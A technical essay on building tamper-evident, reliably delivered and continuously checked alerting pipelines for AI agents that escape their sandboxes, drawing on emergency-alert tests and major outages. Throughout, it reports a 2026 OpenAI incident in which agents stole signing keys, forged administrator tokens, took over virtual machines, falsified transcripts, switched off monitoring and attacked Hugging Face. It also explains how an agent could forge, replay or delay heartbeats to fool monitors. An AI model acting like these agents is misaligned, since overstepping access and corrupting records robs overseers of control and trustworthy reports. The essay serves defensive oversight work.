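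An inclusion proof applies to one version of the log, so it doesn't show whether the operator has changed older alerts since the previous version. An auditor can check this by asking for a consistency proof, which shows that the new version contains everything in the old one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor kept the root R from when the log had four alerts, and it now has eight. The new root should be H(R, S), where S is the root of a small tree over alerts 5 to 8. The operator supplies S, and the auditor computes H(R, S) and compares it with the new root. If someone has changed alert 2 in the meantime, the new tree no longer contains R, and the operator can't find an S that makes the two match. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

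The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that verify the identity of websites. Anyone can search the logs for wrongly issued certificates. *Right to History* (2026), a paper on recording the actions of AI agents, says the system now protects billions of certificates.

The method is fast enough for alerts. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events a second to its log on a single processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware did the signing. Their conference slides also give a rate of more than 8,000 audits a second. A developer with a million alerts a day would average about twelve a second, so the processing time for the cryptography is hardly a reason to leave alerts unprotected.

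Alerts sometimes contain personal data that a developer has to erase later. In the Crosby and Wallach design, the parties agree in advance on which events the operator may delete, and the operator can then prove that it has deleted nothing else.

### One log with two histories

A dishonest operator can keep two trees, one with the alert about run 212 and one without it. The security team gets roots and proofs from the first tree, and an outside auditor gets them from the second. Every inclusion proof and consistency proof succeeds because each tree is internally consistent. The team and the auditor can discover the deception only by comparing roots.

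Crosby and Wallach therefore require everyone who adds an event to pass the resulting signed root to auditors immediately. The auditors exchange these roots and demand proofs that they are consistent with one another. Alternatively, the operator can publish each root where everyone can see it. At least one auditor must check each root, and the design assumes that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

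Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Recipients accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If there are five witnesses and recipients require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both of two conflicting histories. An honest witness won't do that, so the operator needs at least three dishonest ones. In general, with n witnesses and q required signatures, at least 2q − n witnesses must sign both histories.

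Requiring more signatures makes cheating harder but the system easier to stall. In the example, nobody can accept a new root if two of the five witnesses are offline. A developer should therefore deliver the alert first and collect the signatures afterwards. The engineer needs to act on the scan within minutes, while proof that nobody removed the alert is mostly useful in the later investigation.

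AI developers might ask a government institute, an auditing firm or even a competitor to act as a witness. The witness sees only hashes of the alerts. An inclusion proof does leak a little information, because it contains the hash of a neighbouring alert. Alerts tend to follow templates, so a reader could guess the neighbour's text and hash the guess to check it. Adding a long random value to each alert before hashing prevents this.

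### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed this exact message, and that person may have stolen the key. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into the server that supplied them with software packages and obtained the key it used to sign administrator tokens. They then forged a token, and the server accepted it. OpenAI reports a more basic failure on the same server a few weeks earlier, when an agent submitted a forged token with an invalid signature and received a valid administrator token in return.

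Some of the agents started using signatures themselves. They communicated through an improvised message board where anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another. According to Wijk and colleagues, at least 19 agents then posted public keys, and agents sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. A signature showed only that a message came from whichever agent had first claimed the name. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

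Like the code word in the false alert of 1971, a signature doesn't prove that a message is true. If an intruder feeds false readings to a sensor, the sensor signs them like any others. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge the same limit in their system, since a malicious client could put garbage into the log. Tamper evidence would then show only that the garbage hadn't been changed since it was logged. To find out whether a record is true, the developer has to compare it with another record of the same event from a source that the intruder doesn't control. OpenAI's automated comparison of transcripts with network records is a check of this kind.

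### Records of what AI agents did

Several groups have recently applied these methods to AI agents. *Right to History* presents PunkGo, which records agents' actions at the operating-system level in a Merkle-tree log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a local hash chain with regular commitments to a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. It also describes related projects such as ProofTrail, which provides Merkle proofs for the receipts of an agent's tool calls. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, defines a common format for agents' audit records, with a hash chain and optional signatures.

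Regular commitments leave a gap in which an alert can be altered undetected. If the recorder commits its latest hash to an outside ledger every ten minutes, someone who controls the local machine can rewrite an alert recorded at 02:14 until the next commitment at 02:20. For rare and serious alerts, the recorder could commit immediately.

Where the recorder runs matters at least as much as the cryptography, because an agent that can reach the recorder can falsify events before they enter the log. In the July incident, agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, so they could have reached even a recorder running one layer outside the sandbox.

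Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. The falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that the tampering it observed had not affected its logs.

The two findings may concern different records. Wijk and colleagues describe alterations in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, whereas OpenAI refers to the logs that reach its graders and monitors and does not say whether these are the same transcripts. If the records are different, both findings can be correct. If they are the same, OpenAI may mean that the logs accurately stored whatever the agents' tools returned, even when it was false. A monitor would then have received an intact record of something that didn't happen. The investigators could not resolve the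 question because they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

The investigators saw no agent succeed in editing its stored transcript, although many wanted to. Some agents realized they could change the logs inside their own containers but correctly concluded that the authoritative copy was elsewhere. This is consistent with the forward-secure log, in which an intruder can forge new entries but not rewrite old ones. Here, an outside copy may have been enough to produce the same result.

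The evidence about the message board is weaker. OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held them. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had stored a daily hash of the board where the agents could not reach it, Wijk and colleagues could have checked every entry up to the last hash taken before the agents gained those rights.

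### A developer that holds the keys

An outside recipient of an alert, such as a regulator or an affected company, may worry about tampering by the developer as well as by an agent or an intruder. The developer owns the sensors, the log and the keys, and it may have commercial reasons to suppress an alert. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that a log the operator runs within its own trust domain may provide tamper evidence, but readers still have to trust the operator.

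The strength of the objection depends on when the developer interferes. If it alters an alert after independent witnesses have signed the root, anyone with the old root can expose the change. If it refuses to hand over a logged alert, outsiders can at least see that the entry exists and ask why they can't read it. But if it stops the alert from entering the log, every proof will still succeed. Numbering the alerts doesn't help, because a developer that controls the sensor can renumber the ones that remain.

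Outsiders can sometimes detect missing records by comparing two sources. Wijk and colleagues took fifteen messages about the attack on Hugging Face from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They could match only three messages to their first set of transcripts, and a more detailed search by OpenAI matched six. OpenAI later supplied a much larger set, and a new sample suggested that the agents in it accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. There was no sign that OpenAI had deliberately withheld anything. It had picked the first set by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the search missed many of the agents. The comparison worked because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. But both came from OpenAI, so a dishonest developer could in principle have edited them to match.

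The law helps only partly. Some developers must notify authorities of certain incidents, which makes withholding an alert riskier. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but *Agent Flight Recorder* points out that the Act doesn't require cryptographic tamper evidence.

The objection is less serious for alerts that stay within the developer, which usually wants its own engineers to hear about an escaped agent. A team might still be tempted to remove an alert that could stop its training run. The developer can reduce that temptation by giving the keys and the log to a different team.

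The objection is correct for alerts that outsiders rely on, unless the outsiders control part of the pipeline. They could run their own sensor or receive alerts at the same time as the developer's staff. It would take less work to have the detector send an outside party the hash of each alert as soon as the alert fires, before anyone at the developer has read it. The developer could still withhold the contents, but it could no longer deny that there had been an alert. If the developer switched the detector off, the hashes would stop arriving, and the outside party would have to work out whether the detector was off or had found nothing.

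## Reliable delivery: getting the alert to someone who can act

Sending an outside party the hash of an alert proves that the alert existed, but it doesn't notify anyone who can respond. Delivery succeeds only when the right recipient has the alert in time to act on it. For the agent in run 212, that means an engineer who is awake, knows how to pause the run and has permission to do so. How much time she has depends on the incident. In the Hugging Face intrusion, it was a matter of hours.

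### What an acknowledgement proves

Several points between the detector and the engineer can report back on an alert, and each report proves something different.

| Status | What it proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The detector's software released the message | The network is down |
| Accepted | The channel's server has a copy | The engineer's phone is off |
| Displayed | The phone showed the alert | The phone is in another room |
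| Read | Someone opened the alert | She was half asleep and closed it again |
| Taken charge of | A named person has agreed to deal with it | She can't reach the controls, or doesn't know whether she may use them |

Messaging services often report success when their own server accepts the message. A developer that counts those reports as deliveries will overestimate how many alerts reach people. The FCC's *September 2022 WEA Performance Exercise* (2023) used a stricter measure for Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA), the US system for warnings on mobile phones. The FCC and 37 emergency management agencies compared the number of people whose phones presented a test message with the number who should have seen it.

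Software can confirm the first three stages, but only a person can take charge. The pipeline should therefore keep sending the alert, or send it to someone else, until a person does. It also helps to give the engineer two buttons, "I've seen this" and "I'm handling this", because with a single "acknowledge" button her colleagues can't tell which she means. Acknowledging an alert doesn't by itself stop a run, as OpenAI found on 20 September.

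### Retries and duplicates

A sender can resend an alert at set intervals until it receives an acknowledgement. Engineers call this at-least-once delivery because the recipient gets one or more copies, provided the channel eventually works. At-most-once delivery avoids duplicates by never resending a message, so a lost alert never arrives. Alarms should use at-least-once delivery because an extra copy is much less harmful than a missing one.

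If an alert arrives but its acknowledgement is lost, the sender retries and the engineer's phone receives a duplicate. The sender therefore gives each alert a unique identifier and keeps it the same on every retry and every channel, and the phone stores the identifiers it has received. If another copy of alert 5071 arrives, the phone doesn't ring again, but it does send another acknowledgement so that the sender stops retrying. If the agent later logs in to one of the machines it scanned, that update needs a new identifier so that the phone doesn't discard it as a duplicate.

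Mobile phone warnings in the US have no common identifier. The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026) explains that each phone company assigns its own, so a phone that roams onto another company's network may show the same warning twice. One company uses different identifiers for each generation of its network. The FCC thinks these differences may have caused some of the duplicate warnings that confused people during the Los Angeles County wildfires of 2025. Broadcasters' equipment compares alerts byte by byte, so it also counts two copies of one warning as separate warnings if their location codes differ slightly.

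The FCC proposes a universal identifier for phone warnings. FEMA's alerting gateway, IPAWS, already assigns one to every message, but these identifiers are too long to send conveniently to phones, so the FCC suggests shortening them with a hash function. If the hash is too short, two different warnings may get the same identifier, and a phone will suppress the second as a duplicate. If a phone stores 100 warnings, the chance that at least two share an identifier is about 7% with 16 bits and about one in a million with 32.

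The retry schedule also matters. In 2021, AT&T told the FCC that it repeated phone warnings every 60 seconds. Verizon repeated them once, after a minute, and T-Mobile sent a test message six times, five minutes apart, on its newer networks. A phone with no signal for the first three minutes would have missed Verizon's warning. The FCC is now considering a rule that would require a repeat at least every 60 seconds while a warning is active.

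### Outages and queues

If a channel is down, the sender should save the alert to disk, so that a restart doesn't erase it, and send it when the channel recovers. The saved alert must include the time of the original event, so that an engineer who receives it at 05:14 can see that the agent began scanning three hours earlier. For a serious alert, the sender should also switch to another channel after a minute or two instead of waiting for the first to recover.

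When the channel recovers, all the stored alerts are ready to send at once. Suppose 1,200 minor alerts are waiting and the channel can send two a second. If it sends them in order of arrival, a serious alarm behind them waits ten minutes. A priority queue sends the most serious message first, so the alarm waits only for the message already being sent, about half a second.

The priority has to apply all the way to the recipient. If the developer sorts its own queue but its pager company handles messages in order of arrival, an alarm can still get stuck behind minor alerts on the pager company's server. The developer should also reserve some storage for alarms, because a priority queue can't help if the disk is too full to store the alarm.

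### Two generals and a missing messenger

No number of retries can make both sides certain of delivery. Computer scientists illustrate this with two generals who are camped on opposite sides of an enemy and will win only if they attack together. They communicate by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

The first general sends "attack at dawn" but won't attack unless he knows the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. Now the second general doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and he won't attack until he knows. If the first general confirms the confirmation, he is again unsure whether his own message arrived.

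A short proof shows that no cleverer exchange would work:

1. Suppose some plan with a finite number of messages guarantees that the generals attack together, whichever messengers the enemy captures. Take the plan with the fewest messages.
2. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he must attack in either case.
3. Because the plan guarantees a joint attack, the other general must also attack in either case.
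4. The last message therefore makes no difference, and the generals could leave it out.
5. That gives a working plan with fewer messages, which contradicts the first step.

Like the generals, the detector and the engineer can't be certain that they agree, but they don't need to be. Suppose the detector will pause run 212 at 02:20 unless the engineer takes charge first. She takes charge at 02:18, but her acknowledgement is lost and the detector pauses the run anyway. The mismatch over who was in charge caused an unnecessary pause, whereas a general who attacks alone loses his army. Because either side can safely act alone, real alerting systems use a deadline and a default action that takes effect if no answer arrives in time.

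Retries are still worth having because they make failure less likely. If each attempt fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, five attempts will all fail once in 100,000 times. But attempts during an outage are not independent, so if the network is down for an hour, all five will probably fail.

### Three channels with a shared weakness

The same problem affects backup channels. Suppose the detector sends every alarm by pager, chat and email at the same time, and each channel fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

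0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. This cause occurs 0.1% of the time, and each channel has a further 0.9% chance of failing by itself. The chance of losing the alarm is now roughly

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times worse. A fourth channel with the same weakness leaves the result at about one in a thousand. Halving the shared cause halves the number of lost alarms.

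At a loss rate of one in a thousand, a developer with ten alarms a year would lose about one a century. This assumes that channels fail no more often during incidents than at other times. The real risk could be much higher, because an agent that breaks into the company's login system creates an incident and may disable several channels at the same moment.

Four shared causes are particularly easy to overlook:

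- **One identity provider.** If staff use the same login service for chat, email and the controls that pause a run, a fault in that service locks them out of everything.
- **One cloud region.** Two alerting companies may rent computers in the same group of data centers.
- **One phone.** A text, a call and an app notification all depend on the same battery.
- **One on-call list.** If the list still names an engineer who left in May, every channel will deliver the alarm perfectly to the wrong person.

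A fault can also spread along the chain that carries an alert. Radio World describes a 2021 nationwide test of broadcast warnings in which one Kansas participant sent out the alert without its audio. Of the 41 other participants monitoring it, 32 reported relaying the alert. Having many recipients did not protect against an error at their common source.

### Two outages that disabled the repair tools

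On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went offline. According to Facebook (2021), a command meant to assess capacity during routine maintenance instead disconnected every data center from the backbone network that links them. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but a bug stopped it from doing so.

A precaution then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller facilities run its DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into the numbers that computers use to find each other. When these servers can't reach a data center, they are supposed to stop advertising their location to the rest of the internet, because the loss of contact suggests a bad network connection. When the whole backbone went down, they all stopped at once, so nobody could find them even though they were still running.

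Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centers through the ordinary network, and many of their internal tools for investigating outages had stopped working because they depended on DNS. Their out-of-band access, a separate route for managing equipment when the main one fails, was also down. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where strong physical security delayed them. The hardware was also designed to be difficult to modify, even for people with physical access.

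OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024 began with an attempt to improve monitoring. *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that the company installed a new telemetry service, which collects measurements, across its clusters (groups of computers that work together). The service made thousands of machines send demanding requests to the control plane, the part of each cluster that administers the rest, and overwhelmed it in most of the large clusters. A trial on a smaller cluster had shown no problem. Stored DNS records kept services working for a while, which hid the damage as the installation spread.

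The alerts worked, reaching engineers at 3:13 p.m. By 3:16, just as customers began to notice problems, the engineers knew the cause. They had to remove the new service, but doing so required the control plane, which was too busy to respond. They simultaneously tried shrinking the clusters, blocking new requests and adding capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, and the last at 7:38.

An engineer who gets an alert can't do much about it if she can't reach the controls. A developer therefore needs two separate routes, one from the detector to the engineer and another from the engineer to the controls. Neither should depend on the company's main network, DNS or login service. For run 212, the detector could place an automated call over the public phone network, and the engineer could cut off the host computer with a switch that works even when the company network is down. After its outage,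 OpenAI promised similar "break-glass" access that would let engineers reach the control plane in any circumstances.

Facebook already had a separate route, but it failed with everything else. The company regularly practised for major failures by switching off whole data centers or regions, but it had never simulated the loss of its entire backbone. A developer has to test whether a channel is separate by disconnecting the main network in a drill and checking that the phone still rings, because a diagram can't confirm it.

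### Delivery rates in nationwide tests

The best public measurements of a large alerting pipeline come from the US Emergency Alert System (EAS), which carries warnings over radio and television. An EAS alert can reach a station by two routes. The older route is a relay, in which stations monitor other stations and pass on the alerts they hear. The newer route uses the internet, with each station's equipment regularly checking IPAWS for alerts.

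Either route can deliver the alert first. FEMA's *2016 IPAWS EAS National Test Report* (2017) found that 49% of full-power stations got that year's test from the internet first. FEMA had expected about half, because the equipment checked for internet alerts only every 30 seconds and a broadcast could arrive between checks.

The table gives results from five of the seven nationwide tests through 2023. The 2011 figures come from the GAO, Congress's audit office; the 2017 figures from the FCC; the 2019 and 2021 figures from Communications Daily's *2021 US EAS Test an Improvement but Has PEP Issues* (2022); and the 2023 figures from TV Tech's *Nationwide EAS Test Numbers Improve*.

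| Year | Received the test | Retransmitted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 82% | 61% |
| 2017 | 95.8% | 91.9% |
| 2019 | 82.5% | 79.8% |
| 2021 | 89.3% | 87.1% |
| 2023 | 96.6% | 93.6% |

The participants reported these results themselves, and by January 2013 only 61% of broadcasters and cable operators had reported for 2011. The percentages also track the test only as far as the station, so they don't show how many people heard or understood it.

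The FCC attributes most of the improvement from 2021 to 2023 to the second route, the internet, since the 2021 test used broadcasts alone. The share of participants that missed the message fell from 10.7% to 3.4%. If the internet route had been as unreliable as the broadcasts but independent of them, the share would have fallen to about 1.1%. This comparison is rough, because other things changed in those two years and nobody measured the internet route by itself. Independence was unlikely anyway, because both routes end at the same station, usually in the same device.

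About 23% of EAS units in the 2023 test either had old software or could no longer receive regular updates. *FCC Releases October 2023 National EAS Test Report* (2024) gives a receipt rate of 97% for fully updated equipment and 90% for equipment its manufacturer no longer supported, so the unsupported units missed the message about three times as often. The corresponding retransmission rates were 95% and 85%. Participants also reported wrongly configured equipment, poor audio, incorrect clocks and problems with the stations they monitored. Failures of monitored stations were the largest single complication in 2019, according to the FCC report quoted in *FCC Report on 2019 Nationwide Emergency Alert Test* (Donelan, 2020).

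Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Report Notes Internet Failures in Emergency Alert Test* (2024) reports that internet faults accounted for only 6.1% of the problems with receiving the 2023 test, but two of them affected stations among the 72 that feed national alerts into the broadcast chain. One station lost its internet service and the other had a very slow connection. Both should have picked up the test over the air, but neither did. The FCC advised monitoring several independent sources.

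Results were far worse in some US territories. Only 20% of participants in the Northern Mariana Islands and 33.3% in Guam retransmitted the test. A typhoon had hit both earlier that year. The national average of 93.6% obscures these failures in places where people were probably more likely than most to need a warning.

### The price of another channel

Every extra channel costs money, creates duplicates and gives an attacker another way in. NCTA, the cable industry association, asked the FCC to phase out the old broadcast chain, which NCTA traced to the Cold War. The FCC declined in June 2026, saying the chain makes alerting more resilient. Broadcasters had argued that the chain still works when a disaster knocks out internet and mobile service.

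Plenty of evidence supports the security part of the objection. In late 2025, attackers took over poorly protected equipment at several radio stations and broadcast emergency tones along with an offensive song. More than a decade earlier, others had used hacked equipment to warn of a zombie attack. The FCC now requires stations to use strong passwords, install security updates promptly and restrict remote access. It puts the cost at $26 million, which it considers an overestimate.

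Stronger security can also make a backup less independent. The FCC is considering digital signatures for the broadcast chain, where they would have to be sent as sound. One estimate is that this would add 8.6 seconds. The delay would probably recur at every relay, so an alert that passed through four stations might arrive about 34 seconds late. Stations would also need the internet to fetch new certificates to check signatures, typically once a year, so during a long internet outage a station might reject a genuine alert sent over the broadcast chain, which exists for such outages. Signatures on the internet route have caused little trouble so far, with only 23 of 20,682 participants reporting a problem with them in the 2023 test.

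Emergency access to the controls involves a similar risk, because an AI agent could use it too. Facebook concluded that its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. An AI developer has even more reason for caution if its agents are good at breaking into computers. But a slow response gives an escaped agent more time, so strict security isn't clearly safer.

The objection is convincing against a fourth channel that resembles the first three, because it would add cost and risk while barely changing the one-in-a-thousand figure. It is much weaker against a single channel that shares almost nothing with the others. The developer can reserve that channel for its top-level alarm, which keeps the cost and the number of duplicates low. It can also let messages on that channel pause a run but not restart one or cancel an alarm, so an attacker who forges a message can cause only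 an unnecessary pause.

Broadcasters' equipment has to reject messages that fail a signature check, but an AI developer could instead show the alarm to the engineer with the label "sender not verified". She can then look at run 212 herself, so an expired certificate won't silence a real alarm.

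## Liveness checks: telling silence from failure

If an engineer's phone stays quiet all night, she can't tell whether nothing has happened or part of the alerting pipeline has stopped working. Experience doesn't help much when incidents are rare. A developer whose pipeline raises two real alarms a year on average will go six months without one about 37% of the time, even if every part works. The developer therefore needs a liveness check, a regular signal or test that makes a dead pipeline noticeable.

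### The alarm software that froze in 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada. The US–Canadian task force that investigated it traced part of the cause to the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, where the alarm software had frozen shortly after 14:14. The software gave no sign that it had stopped, and nothing in the system regularly checked that it was running.

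At 14:27 a major power line shut off and came back on. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, phoned five minutes later to ask about it, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm or log entry for the event. Between 15:05 and 15:41, the same line and two others failed after touching trees. For over an hour, nobody in the control room realised the computers were malfunctioning.

FirstEnergy did have a check on its servers. When the server running the alarm software crashed at 14:41, the system automatically paged a support engineer. The frozen software moved to a backup server, which crashed at 14:54. By 15:08 the support staff had restarted the machines, which seemed healthy, but the alarm software was still frozen. The staff didn't ask the operators whether their alarms had come back.

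The server check missed the fault for its first 27 minutes and again after the restart because it tested only whether the servers were running. FirstEnergy needed to know whether an alarm could still reach the operators.

### Four kinds of check

Engineers use several kinds of liveness check, and each has its own blind spots.

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The sensor sends a message at fixed intervals, and a receiver raises an alarm if the messages stop | A sensor that is running but no longer detects anything |
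| Watchdog timer | A timer restarts the machine unless the program on it keeps resetting the timer | A broken program that still resets the timer, and any fault outside the machine |
| Dead man's switch | A default action follows unless a signal keeps arriving, as when a train brakes because the driver has let go of a pedal | Anything that keeps the signal going after the driver has collapsed, such as a weight on the pedal |
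| End-to-end test alert | Someone stages an artificial incident at the start of the pipeline and checks that the right recipient gets the alert | A fault that begins after the last test, and incidents unlike the staged one |

People use the names for liveness checks loosely. For example, *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts*, a PromLabs lesson on monitoring software, treats "watchdog alert", "dead man's switch" and "heartbeat alert" as synonyms.

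A receiver can detect a missing heartbeat only if it has a record that one is due. OpenAI's agents sometimes launched workloads with monitoring switched off, and such a workload never sends a first heartbeat. The receiver therefore needs a list of everything that is running from a source other than the monitors. The program that assigns jobs to machines could supply it.

### A slow sensor and a dead one

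A failure detector is a program that judges from the messages it receives whether another program has crashed. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes these detectors by two properties: completeness, which means that the detector eventually suspects every crashed program, and accuracy, which limits how often it suspects a program that is still running. Each property is easy to achieve alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every program or accurate by suspecting none.

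If messages can take any length of time to arrive, no detector can guarantee both that it will detect every crash and that it will never declare a working sensor dead. Suppose the receiver declares a sensor dead after five minutes of silence. The sensor may have crashed right after its last heartbeat, or it may be running normally while the network delays the next heartbeat for six minutes. At five minutes the receiver has the same evidence in both cases, so it has to give the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them. Waiting ten minutes doesn't solve the problem, because the network could delay the heartbeat for eleven.

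Chandra and Toueg studied detectors that make mistakes and correct them. In one scheme, the receiver suspects a sensor when its heartbeat is late. If the heartbeat then arrives, the receiver withdraws the suspicion and waits longer next time. On most real networks, this eventually reduces the mistakes. An AI developer should limit how long the wait can grow, because an agent that can delay heartbeats could cause repeated false suspicions until the receiver waits an hour before reacting.

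A system called Isis avoided having to tell slow programs from crashed ones by shutting down any program that seemed to have crashed. If the program was still running, the shutdown made the mistaken classification correct. A developer could similarly restart any sensor that seems dead and pause the runs it covers until it is back, so that it matters much less whether the sensor was slow or dead.

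### How many missed heartbeats to allow

Suppose the sensor for run 212 sends a heartbeat every minute, the network loses 1% of heartbeats independently of one another, and the receiver raises an alarm after three misses in a row. The chance that three particular heartbeats from a healthy sensor all go missing is 0.01³, or one in a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of false alarms is

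525,600 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.53 a year

or about one every two years. If the sensor dies just after its 02:00 heartbeat, the receiver misses the heartbeats of 02:01, 02:02 and 02:03 and raises the alarm three minutes after the failure. If the sensor dies just before 02:01, the alarm comes after two minutes.

With an interval of d minutes and a threshold of k misses, the receiver raises about (525,600 / d) × 0.01ᵏ false alarms a year and takes between (k − 1)d and kd minutes to detect a real failure.

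| Interval | Misses in a row | False alarms | Time to detect a dead sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 14 a day | Up to 1 minute |
| 1 minute | 2 | 1 a week | 1 to 2 minutes |
| 1 minute | 3 | 1 every 2 years | 2 to 3 minutes |
| 1 minute | 4 | 1 every 190 years | 3 to 4 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 3 | 1 every 10 years | 10 to 15 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 3 | 3 a year | 20 to 30 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 4 | 1 every 32 years | 30 to 40 seconds |

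These figures are for one sensor. A developer with 1,000 sensors, each sending a heartbeat a minute with a threshold of three, would get about ten false alarms a week.

The last row looks better than the one-in-two-years setting on both counts, but requires six times as many messages. The calculation also assumes independent losses, and networks tend to lose messages in bursts. In *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (2004), Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues sent about ten heartbeats a second from Switzerland to Japan for a week. The network lost only 0.4% of the nearly six million heartbeats, but there were 814 bursts of loss, 48 of them more than 25 heartbeats long. If the losses had been independent, there would probably not have been even three misses in a row.

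The longest burst lasted nearly two minutes. A burst that long would remove at least ten heartbeats sent ten seconds apart and set off a false alarm, but no more than two sent a minute apart. Spacing heartbeats farther apart therefore has some value that the table doesn't show.

The simplest way for a receiver to detect a late heartbeat is to start a timer when the previous one arrives. If the timer runs out before the next heartbeat, the receiver suspects that the sensor has failed. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) identifies two flaws in this method. If a heartbeat arrives unusually fast, the timer for the next one starts early, which makes a false suspicion more likely. If the last heartbeat before a crash is very slow, the timer starts late and the receiver takes longer to notice the crash.

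Chen and colleagues' alternative ties each deadline to when the sensor was due to send the heartbeat. If the sensor sends one every minute, on the minute, and the receiver allows ten seconds, the receiver checks at 02:05:10 whether it has the 02:05 heartbeat or a later one. It will detect any crash within 70 seconds, however slow the network is. This version needs clocks that agree, but they also worked out one that doesn't.

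They also showed that a single accuracy figure can mislead. Two detectors may both be right about a healthy sensor 75% of the time, while one makes four times as many mistakes and corrects each four times as fast. An on-call engineer would much prefer the one with fewer, longer mistakes, because each mistake might wake her.

### Suspicion on a scale

A fixed threshold gives only two answers, alive or dead. The detector that Hayashibara and colleagues designed gives a number, φ (phi), which rises the longer a heartbeat is overdue:

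φ = −log₁₀ P(t)

Here t is the time since the last heartbeat, and P(t) is the probability that a healthy sensor's next heartbeat would take longer than t to arrive. The detector estimates P from recent arrival times, which it assumes follow a normal distribution. φ is 1 when P is 10%, 2 when P is 1%, and so on.

Suppose heartbeats usually arrive 60 seconds apart, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. After 70 seconds of silence, φ is about 1.6, and after 80 seconds it is about 4.5. If the standard deviation were 20 seconds, φ would be only 0.8 after 80 seconds. The same delay is much more suspicious on the more regular network, and the detector adjusts for this without anyone changing a setting.

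The developer can then set a different threshold for each response. It might mark the sensor yellow on a dashboard at a φ of 1, stop new runs from starting under that sensor at 3, and page the engineer at 8. Apache Pekko, a toolkit for programs that run across many machines, uses this method with one heartbeat a second by default, according to its *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* documentation.

Developers shouldn't take the probabilities literally, however. A φ of 8 should mean a one-in-100-million chance of a mistake, but in the test between Switzerland and Japan, single lost heartbeats still caused false suspicions at that level. These became rarer only as the threshold rose from 8 to 12. The normal distribution accounts for heartbeats that arrive a little late but not for ones that never arrive. Developers should set thresholds using their own records of false suspicions.

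### Forged and repeated heartbeats

An agent that disables a sensor can hide this by sending the heartbeats itself. A digital signature stops the agent from forging heartbeats, but if every heartbeat contains the same signed text, "sensor 4 is running", the agent can record one and resend it every minute. The signature is valid each time because the sensor produced it.

Each heartbeat therefore needs a value that the sensor has never used before. The simplest choice is a counter. Once the receiver has accepted heartbeat 5071, it rejects any heartbeat numbered 5071 or lower. In a stronger method, the receiver sends the sensor an unpredictable number and requires a signed reply containing it. The agent can't have recorded that reply in advance, because nobody knew the number.

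Neither method helps if the agent has the sensor's key. The agents that obtained sensor credentials at OpenAI in July 2026 might have been able to produce fresh heartbeats with valid signatures. A sensor's report of a staged incident is harder to fake. If the developer secretly makes a test connection that the sensor should report, an agent with the key still has to find out about the connection before it can forge the report.

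### An alert that never stops

Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, evaluates rules and passes any alerts to a program called Alertmanager, which sends them on. Many of its users add a rule that is always true, so there is always one alert active. PromLabs describes how this works:

1. The rule produces an alert regardless of what is happening.
2. Alertmanager sends the alert to an outside service every few minutes.
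3. The outside service expects each message by a certain time, with some slack, and notifies staff if one doesn't arrive.

When an alert is meant to fire continuously, its disappearance signals a failure. Prometheus Operator's troubleshooting guide *Watchdog* lists the likely causes as a wrongly configured Alertmanager, bad credentials, a wrong address or a firewall. Prometheus's documentation recommends testing the whole path an alert takes rather than setting separate alerts on each component, partly to reduce noise.

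The outside service is essential. Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts*, the documentation for a database product, describes the same kind of alert, except that it goes to a "null receiver", which discards it. This avoids unwanted notifications, but nobody gets a message if the alert disappears. Someone would have to watch the monitoring screen or have another program check it.

The always-firing alert also doesn't test the entire alerting pipeline, although Prometheus Operator describes it as doing so. Its rule is true whatever the sensors report, so it would keep firing even if every sensor had failed. The alert normally stops at the outside service, so it doesn't test the engineer's phone either.

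### Where the checking can stop

The outside service can fail too, and so can any monitor added to check on it, so the last monitor in the chain always goes unchecked.

Two monitors can check each other instead. Suppose each fails once a year and staff repair it within an hour. If the failures are independent, both would be down together about once in 4,400 years (a chance of about 2/8,766 a year). As with backup channels, a shared cause, such as an outage at a cloud provider they both use, could make this far more frequent.

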